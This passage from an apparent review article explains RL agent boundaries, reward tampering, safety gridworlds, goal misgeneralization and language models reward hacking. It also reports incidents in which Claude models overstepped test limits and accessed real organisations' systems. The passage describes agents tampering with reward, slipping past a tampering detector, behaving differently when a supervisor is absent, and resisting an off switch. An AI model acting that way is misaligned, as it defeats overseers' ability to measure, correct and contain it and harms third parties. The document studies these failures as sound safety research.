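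*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on this work. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which describes the agent and everything around it. The agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, so an agent's choice can be evidence about the rest of the world.

Two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other's choice is independent, defecting always gives the agent a higher score. But if the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7. This is the reasoning of *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* counts only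 what the action causes, so it recommends defecting.

The paper doesn't have to assume such links between agents, because its prior gives more probability to universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Play then approaches what the paper calls a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar it is to the others. These idealized agents have unlimited computing power.

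A prediction task can also contain such links. If an earlier copy of a classifier wrote the labels, the classifier's inclination to answer 4 is evidence that the label is 4, even when the image shows a 9. The classification MDP can include these labels in its reward function, but it can't represent why they match the classifier's mistakes.

### Influence outside the action channel

In the MDP, the classifier's only output is a digit. A real classifier also uses electricity, gives off heat and takes time. Suppose a model predicts the power use of the rack of computers it runs on. Other jobs draw 10 kilowatts, and the model draws up to 2 more, depending on how long it computes. It can make a prediction of 12 come true by computing long enough to draw the full 2. Training that rewards accuracy can reinforce this behavior, and comparing the predictions with the meter readings would not reveal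 it, because the predictions would be accurate. An MDP whose only action is the predicted number cannot represent the behavior, because it has no variable for computing time.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) work out when a boundary around an agent is justified. They start from a world with no agent in it, such as Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so a patch of cells can act as an agent, with some cells for its input, some for its output and the rest for its internal state.

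The next state of a 10-by-10 square of cells depends on the square itself and the 44 cells around it, and its state two steps ahead depends on 96 surrounding cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some number of steps, the input cells are the only outside cells that affect the agent's internal state, then the rest of the world is a partially observed MDP for that agent. The boundary thus depends on which parts of the world can influence which others, and over how many steps. For a program on a real computer, the condition fails if the power is cut or someone edits the parameters, since neither event reaches the program as an observation.

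They also prove that an embedded agent can't produce every sequence of responses, because it has a finite number of internal cells in an infinite world. They argue that such an agent should never stop learning, and propose an objective called *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's future behavior is complex but its past experience makes that behavior predictable. In practice, they measure it as the error of a frozen predictor minus the error of a predictor that keeps learning. An agent that stops learning scores zero, so the need for continual learning is largely built into the measure. In a test where agents observed only their own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, but standard nonlinear networks did not. The test is about continual learning and doesn't show whether agents exploit gaps in their boundaries.

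### Environments that respond to the policy

In an MDP, the next state and the reward don't depend on how likely the agent was to take its action, or on what it would have done in another state. A spam filter violates this assumption if spammers study its rule and write messages that it would let through, because the mail it receives then depends on how it would treat messages nobody has sent yet. Performative prediction allows for this dependence, because its distribution D(θ) depends on the whole model. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al.) goes further and considers environments that simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behavior.

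*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better. After a company deploys many careful cars, other drivers learn that the cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Careful driving then does worse than it did when the car chose at random.

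Their simplest formal case is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one that contains 5. A predictor has put 10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor knows the agent's policy, which is to take one box with probability p, and predicts one-boxing with that same probability. The average rewards are

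one box: 10p

both boxes: 5 + 10p.

Taking both boxes is always better by 5 for a given policy. But the average reward of the whole policy is

p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, and one that always takes both gets 5.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its policy converges, it must converge to a *ratifiable* policy, one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can't converge to the best policy. A learner that stops exploring could settle on one box, but only because it no longer finds out what taking both would earn.

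The ordinary policy gradient makes the same mistake. It treats the difference between the two average rewards, −5, as the slope of the policy's value with respect to p, but the true slope is +5. Ratifiable policies resemble performatively stable models, which aren't necessarily the best ones either.

A learner may also fail to converge. In another example from Bell and colleagues, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and goes there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for occasional exploration can't do that, so it never settles. Learners whose choice probabilities vary gradually with the actions' ratings reliably reached the best policy in a variant of this problem, provided they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem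 in which even these learners almost surely don't converge.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It is based on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true environment. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In a Newcomb problem with 10 in the closed box and 1 in the open one, the agent correctly took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent.

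The researchers had given that agent the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, using a model in which the prediction depends on the policy. An ordinary expected-reward calculation using that model would have given the same answer.

Their infra-Bayesian agent did learn in a second test, with two slot machines that paid out 30 and 70 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also had a chance of costing 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

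| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Caution helped when the Bayesian agent's expectations were badly wrong, but it lowered performance when the world was usually safe. The program handles only small problems in which the state doesn't change, so it is far from a method for training large models.

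### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

The classification MDP computes its reward from a stored label that no action can change. Suppose instead that an agent classifies the images by writing and running code, and a script scores its answers against a label file. If the agent has permission to write to that file, it can replace the labels with its own answers and score 100 percent. This is *reward tampering*, which means raising the reward by influencing how it is produced or recorded rather than by doing the task.

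*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the problem with *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes are the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables, and whose arrows show which nodes can influence which. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable for the sake of reward only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove there is one, since an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

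In their basic diagram, an action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which affects the reward R₂. This is the path the designer intends. The program that computes the reward is also a variable, Θ₂, and if the agent can affect it, there is a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there, but the initial reward settings wrongly favor rocks. The settings become correct if the agent visits a user, and the agent can also flip them by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent that plans perfectly sets the rewards for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

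One remedy is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. This removes the arrow from the future reward function Θ₂ to the reward the agent is maximizing. However, Θ₂ will still guide the agent's later actions, so an agent that accounts for this has a reason to keep its current function. It doesn't have that reason if it plans as if its current function would guide all its later actions. Another remedy is to have the agent treat the intended reward as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it.

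| Agent | What it does about the reward settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function, plans for later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its current reward function, ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips settings | Diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

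These are deductions about ideal planners, not results from trained agents. They assume, among other things, that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function lets the user correct it, but it also won't protect that function from accidents. An agent that learns from the user may seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user.

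The agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and give it false input. In a second grid, it can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that predicts well has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, but the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly.

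### A loss in code and a reward read from the world

A supervised training program receives a label and computes the loss itself. As in the flour example, the update from a label ignores any effect the prediction had on that label, while the update from a reward includes such effects. If an output corrupted its label, the model would learn the wrong answer, but training wouldn't favor the output for corrupting the label. Training does reinforce an action for raising the number received as the reward.

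The contrast depends on where the reward or label comes from as well as on the form of the update. If a program computes the reward from fixed text, as in Reinforcement Pre-Training, the reward can be as hard for the model to influence as a label. And if people choose labels by looking at what the model did, the model can affect its own training by influencing those people.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated world to study the difference. An agent collects apples in a three-dimensional room and receives its reward only through the distance between two blocks on the floor, which it can push or throw. An agent trained on this reward went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. One trained to imitate a demonstrator, whose actions it also read from blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone. It could in theory have fixed its blocks in place to make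 the demonstrator easier to imitate, but the researchers saw no clear reason why the imitation update would lead it to do so.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a remedy in this world. A supervisor gives approval scores instead of rewards. The scores already account for an action's later consequences, so the agent can be myopic. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other, and training uses only that approval score.

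Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for collecting apples and 0 for moving the blocks, but moving the blocks adds 10 to whatever score the agent reads. If the agent receives the score for the action it took, moving the blocks gets 10 and collecting gets 1. Now suppose the agent draws the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, and moves the blocks a tenth of the time. The corruption then adds 1 on average to both scores, so collecting gets 2 and moving the blocks gets 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that corruption doesn't change the average update as long as it adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. This condition would fail if the agent had persuaded the supervisor to approve of persuasion.

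| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that about 6 percent of episodes involve accidental tampering. Myopia alone helped a lot because the agent no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still threw any it came across. The detector had caught nearly all tampering by another agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 46 percent of episodes without setting it off. The approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the experiment assumes a supervisor with very good judgment.

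In 2019 Everitt and colleagues wrote that most reinforcement learning agents lacked the ability to tamper seriously. Later papers refer to models that already engage in *reward hacking*, a broader term that includes exploiting flaws in a reward without altering its source. For example, a program that recognizes the test inputs is reward hacking, while one that rewrites the tests is also tampering. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a June 2025 report by METR, an AI evaluation group, titled "Recent frontier models are reward hacking". By October 2026, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had a neutral prompt that described hacks language models had shown during reinforcement learning.

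Such behavior can also appear after training ends. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a language model can adapt to feedback in its context while its parameters stay fixed. A model that receives its score after each attempt can therefore search for ways to raise it, even though no training update follows.

### Redrawing the boundary

One reply to all these problems is that the boundary is a modeling choice. A designer can include the server's temperature, the computing time and the label file in the state, and add actions that change them. This often works. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor that guesses the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and an agent that can't randomize unpredictably. An ordinary MDP can represent those versions. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs and a predictor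 that is right 90 percent of the time, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so an ordinary learner finds the better action.

When the environment responds to the policy, one can treat choosing a whole policy as a single action. Newcomb's problem then becomes a simple bandit with an average reward of 5 + 5p, and a learner that tries different values of p for long enough will find that p = 1 is best. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to policies converge to the best policy they consider. This approach is difficult when there are many policies. There are 10^60,000 ways to assign ten labels to the 60,000 MNIST training images, and a learner that treats each as a separate action gives up what it could learn from individual images.

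Enlarging the environment also doesn't let the agent model it exactly. If the state includes the computer that runs the agent, an exact model of the world has to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Reflective oracles avoid this problem only for idealized agents. Aryal and colleagues conclude that no practical set of hypotheses can contain the true world, so they turn to worst cases.

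For reward tampering, redrawing the boundary can make matters worse. Uesato and colleagues show that standard reinforcement learning already treats the corrupted feedback as the reward of an ordinary MDP. In the blocks example, moving the blocks earns a reward of 10 in that MDP and collecting apples earns 1, so the best policy is to tamper. The MDP describes the situation accurately but leaves out what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues similarly write that a standard MDP can't determine whether an agent is tampering with its reward function. One also has to specify which part of the world is supposed to compute the reward, and under what conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the concern to people, because an agent can treat the humans who set and enforce its goals as another part of the environment to shape.

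Kumar and colleagues therefore model the true reward, which they use to judge the agent, separately from the feedback, which the agent learns from and may corrupt. This lets the researcher see tampering that the agent can't. If corruption can take any form, no algorithm can learn the intended task, since a display stuck at 10 gives no information about the task. Some part of the feedback in the actual system therefore has to stay reliable, for example because the labels are on a separate computer. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold against sufficiently capable agents, so they prefer designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

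## How is the interface used in experiments on learned systems?

Researchers run the agent-environment loop as a program, with a trained agent on one side and a test environment on the other. They can repeat a run, change one factor, and keep a score that the agent never receives. They have found agents that collect rewards without doing the intended task, and others that competently pursue the wrong goal. In most of these tests, researchers also assume that the agent can't reach anything outside the test. That assumption failed when Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' computers during exercises that should have had no internet access.

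### The loop as a program

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's earlier Gym library, the standard interface for many reinforcement learning environments. As *Gymnasium* (2024) explains, an environment has two main functions. *Reset* puts it in a starting state and gives the first observation. *Step* carries out one action, and nothing else moves the simulation forward. Each step returns five things:

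- the next observation
- the reward
- a flag for a natural end, such as a player's death
- a flag for a cutoff from outside the task, such as a time limit
- extra information for the researcher or the training program

The two flags are separate because a learner estimating future rewards must treat a natural end and a cutoff differently. The classification MDP has no end, so a program that stops after 10,000 images has cut it off. In the earlier example, the 75 percent classifier's value at an image it got right was 5.5, of which 4.5 came from later images. If the program wrongly reports the cutoff as a natural end, the learner leaves out the 4.5. Many programs reset automatically, so the observation after the last step already belongs to the next episode. The library *Jaxnasium* (2026) keeps the old episode's final observation in the extra information, so the learner can still estimate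 what would have followed.

The environment needs only a valid action from the agent, so a researcher can replace a neural network with a lookup table or a language model without changing anything else. To repeat a run, the researcher reuses its *seed*, the number that starts the program's random number generator. By convention, Gymnasium's developers give an environment a new version number whenever they change how it behaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises saving the seed, the settings, and the versions of the code and environment with every run, and says that a plot without them isn't a reproducible result.

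### Small tests of single abilities

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents bsuite, a set of small tests each meant to isolate a basic problem in reinforcement learning. Every experiment fixes the environments, the number of episodes and the analysis, so that only the agent varies. The code, *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning (bsuite)*, records results inside the environment, so researchers don't have to change an agent to test it. A full run of one standard agent cost less than six dollars in 2019.

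One of the tests is the digit task as a contextual bandit, with the same rewards of +1 and −1 as in the classification MDP. The test lasts 10,000 episodes and uses 20 seeds. Random guessing earns −0.8 on average and perfect answers earn 1. The score puts these at 0 and 1, so an agent with an average accuracy of p scores

(p − 0.1) / 0.9.

An average accuracy of 75 percent gives 0.72. The average includes the agent's first guesses, so a slow learner scores lower even if it ends up just as accurate. A supervised classifier's test error, by contrast, doesn't count mistakes made during training. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, describes a similar digit environment and notes that supervised training is generally much faster.

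Osband and colleagues repeat the test with random noise in the rewards, and again with the rewards multiplied by a number between 0.01 and 100. Neither change affects which classifier is best. Noise makes learning harder for any agent, but rescaling removes no information, so a drop in the score after rescaling suggests a weakness in the learning algorithm.

Another test measures memory. At the first step, the agent sees either +1 or −1. After that it sees only zeros and a clock until step N, when it has to repeat the number. An agent trained with the policy-gradient method A2C had a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. It did well for N up to 30 and performed close to random guessing for larger N. Two agents based on Q-learning had no memory and failed whenever N was above 1.

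A third test requires exploration. The agent moves down an N-by-N grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, but moving right every time gives an extra reward of 1 at the end. An agent that moves at random gets this extra reward with probability 2^−N, which is about once in a million episodes when N is 20. Of the three agents, only Bootstrapped DQN, a form of Q-learning designed for exploration, performed well as the grid grew.

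Osband and colleagues chose to measure only behavior, which lets them compare agents that work in different ways, but the scores don't explain the behavior. The cutoff near 30 steps could mean that the network lost the number, or that training failed to connect the reward with something the agent saw so long before. Telling these apart would require examining the network's internal state or changing how it learns.

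### A visible reward and a hidden score

bsuite scores an agent on the same rewards it learns from. Krueger and colleagues, in their tests for hidden incentives, instead looked for behavior that the designer didn't want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already built a similar distinction into a set of environments. Each environment has a reward function R, which the agent learns from, and a *performance function* R\*, which measures what the designer wants and is never observed by the agent.

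The environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent can move in four directions, normally loses 1 point per step, and in several of the worlds gains 50 for reaching a goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps. In four of the worlds, R and R\* differ:

| World | What the visible reward leaves out | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Whether the boat gets around the track | Net clockwise progress |
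| Tomato watering | Whether tomatoes that look watered really are | Tomatoes actually watered |
| Absent supervisor | A penalty of 30 for crossing a marked tile, if the supervisor is away | The reward with the penalty always applied |
| Side effects | Damage from pushing a box where it can't come back | The reward minus 5 or 10 for such a push |

In the boat race, the agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can step off an arrow and back on again, gaining 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps without making progress around the track. In the tomato world, the agent can put a bucket over its head, after which every tomato looks watered. A fifth world tests whether an agent will disable its own off switch, and the hidden score for that world counts only episodes in which nobody interrupts the agent.

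In the remaining worlds, R and R\* are the same. One of these worlds contains a flask of whisky that earns the agent 5 points but makes about nine in ten of its later moves random. Drinking the whisky changes how the agent works, which the usual separation between agent and environment rules out.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward, R, fairly well, but they did badly on the hidden score, R\*, where it differed from R. The researchers used 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so a typical run was probably worse than the reported average. They had expected the agents to do badly, since neither was designed to address the hidden objective. They acknowledged that judging an agent by a score it can't see may seem unfair, but argued that real designers often leave part of what they want out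 of the reward. The result is best read as a test of the training method. An agent that learns only from R can't find out about the parts of R\* that R omits, so a method that does better must get that information from another source.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to test how agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can make as many levels as they need.

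Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking because the agent's reward is low.

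During training, "get the coin" and "go right" always led to the same place. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels, the agents did much better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Lin and colleagues solved a similar problem for language models by varying the names of the commands in their training examples.

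The share of coins collected is a poor measure of the agent's goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent ignoring the coin still ran into it in 55.5 percent of test levels, because it was often in the way. The standard agent collected it in 59.1 percent, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at staying alive. The paper's method let the agent explore 50 test levels without reward, after which it collected the coin in 71.7 percent of levels.

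In another of Langosco's tests, agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Neither choice is wrong, because the training reward did not distinguish color from shape. The result shows that this kind of network tends to pick up color rather than shape.

Even the CoinRun agent's wrong goal was hard to identify. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each situation. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic still gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic seemed to value being at the wall, while the actor kept moving right.

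To define goal misgeneralization more precisely, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is trying to reach a goal, or that it follows a fixed rule from what it sees to how it moves. On a 20-by-20 grid, the probability that a path came from a goal-seeking agent was above 0.999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position and 0.07 for mostly random wandering. The researchers generated these paths by formula, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large environments.

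### Plans inside trained networks

Behavior alone often can't show whether an agent plans ahead or relies on well-trained habits. Two groups looked for plans inside DRC, an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Its network has three layers, each with 32 memory values for every square of the board. It learned from rewards alone, without an explicit model of how the game works.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicts from which direction the agent will next enter the square, if at all. Each probe has only 160 parameters, and both did far better than similar probes given the board itself as input. Together,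 the predictions looked like routes from boxes to targets.

A network can contain information it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also tried changing the agent's plan. They designed levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally took. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they also used patterns from random probes. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

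| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied widely, but the trained probes clearly did better. In another test, the agent had to wait five steps before its first move. During the wait, the plan became a better predictor of the agent's later actions, as one would expect if the network was still computing the plan.

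In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plans without probes. They inspected all 96 *channels* of a similar network, each of which holds one value per square, and classified 59 as path channels. A high value in a path channel means that a box or the agent will move off that square in a particular direction. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 percent.

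Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network plans. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks.

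The evidence that these networks plan is strong, because intervening on the plans changes the behavior in the predicted way. So training from rewards can produce planning that the designer didn't build in. But DRC's memory is laid out like the board, which makes its plans unusually easy to locate. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

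### Language models in the gridworlds

The same gridworlds now serve as tests for language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented them as text, with one character per cell, and had the model reply with a move. The prompt gave the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible actions. It didn't mention the goal, the reward or safety, partly so that models wouldn't recognize a published test. Four models from 2025 played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world. The table shows some of the results:

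| World | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Tomato watering | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Absent supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Off switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The high hidden score in the off-switch world was an accident. The Qwen model didn't resist interruption, but only because it misunderstood the world. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after the shutdown that it must have picked the item up.

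The absent-supervisor scores are also easy to misread as evidence that the models took advantage of the supervisor's absence. All four models took the shortcut across the marked tile, which is unsafe by the hidden score, whether or not the supervisor was there. For an agent that does this, the hidden score always includes the penalty of 30, but the visible reward includes it only in the half of episodes with a supervisor. The visible reward should therefore be about 15 higher, and GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7.

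Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom in the four worlds used and showed no comparable gap between visible reward and hidden score. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always takes the shortcut can't average a visible reward above 50 − 15 = 35. If these approximate figures are right, the model often avoided the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it when the supervisor was away, the behavior the test was designed to detect. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth on one arrow, which earned them a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

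Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration. In their view, the models are competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once, so they never discover the intended behavior. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their history, and adding a bonus for varied outputs, but none of these solved the problem.

Their explanation doesn't fit these two worlds well. In one, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of 24 by completing laps, barely more than the 22 the trained models earned by going back and forth. In the other, the safe route earns less than the shortcut when the supervisor is away. Even a model that explored everything would have little or no reason to prefer the intended behavior. The explanation works better for a third world, where a robot must cross an island. The smaller models learned to walk into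 the water because that ended the episode and stopped the loss of 1 point per step. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, and the largest model discovered this in one run.

Stating the goal in the prompt supplies some of what the reward leaves out. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This 31-point gain suggests that an unclear task was a large part of the problem for the Instruct model. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that it isn't the main problem, because the Thinking model reached 48.4 without being told the goal.

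*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) studies another source of information, one-bit danger signals. It uses five of the gridworlds and five text versions set in ordinary work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. The agent's instructions never mention safety. The whisky, for instance, appears as an "item" worth 5 points, and the agent has to learn from experience not to take it.

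### When the test world is not closed

These experiments rely on four assumptions: a reset undoes whatever the agent did, the agent's actions stay inside the environment, the score measures how well the agent does the task, and the agent behaves elsewhere as it does in the test. A gridworld satisfies the first two by construction. If the robot breaks in the water, the next episode starts with a working robot. The only possible actions are four moves that the program defines. A language model with access to a computer, however, can type any command, and the network setup determines what those commands can reach.

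In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption failed. All four happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. In each test, a Claude model was asked to find a hidden piece of text on a practice system and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. In seven runs, four models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and some read or changed real data. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the public versions, as is usual in such tests.

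Resets also failed, because starting a new run doesn't restore a real company's records. Four runs attacked the same company, and in one the model found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Finding the hidden text was also a poor measure of good conduct, because the model could find it whether or not it behaved well along the way. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

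Test environments can be open for other reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access. That model also took unauthorized actions.

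Anthropic's first account described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation. The September assessment says that this account trusted the models' own statements too much. When researchers showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from its run, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so after only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide their actions and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

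The loop let the researchers test what drove the behavior. They went back to a chosen point in the record of a run, changed one observation or added a message, and let the model continue. Claude Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69 percent of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, at 67 percent. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to 0. The model already believed the company was real, but it assumed it had permission.

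In replays of runs by Claude Mythos 5, researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns after reading it. Such comparisons are informative because everything else stays the same. The individual percentages are less informative, because each replay begins partway through a run in which the model may already have been doing harm, and in the longer replays another model generates the computer's responses.

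Anthropic also built simulated versions of the situation to test newer models from the start. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of these tests, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the tests can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 had previously said that an environment was simulated when it was real.

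## Is a model safer for having been trained on labels rather than rewards?

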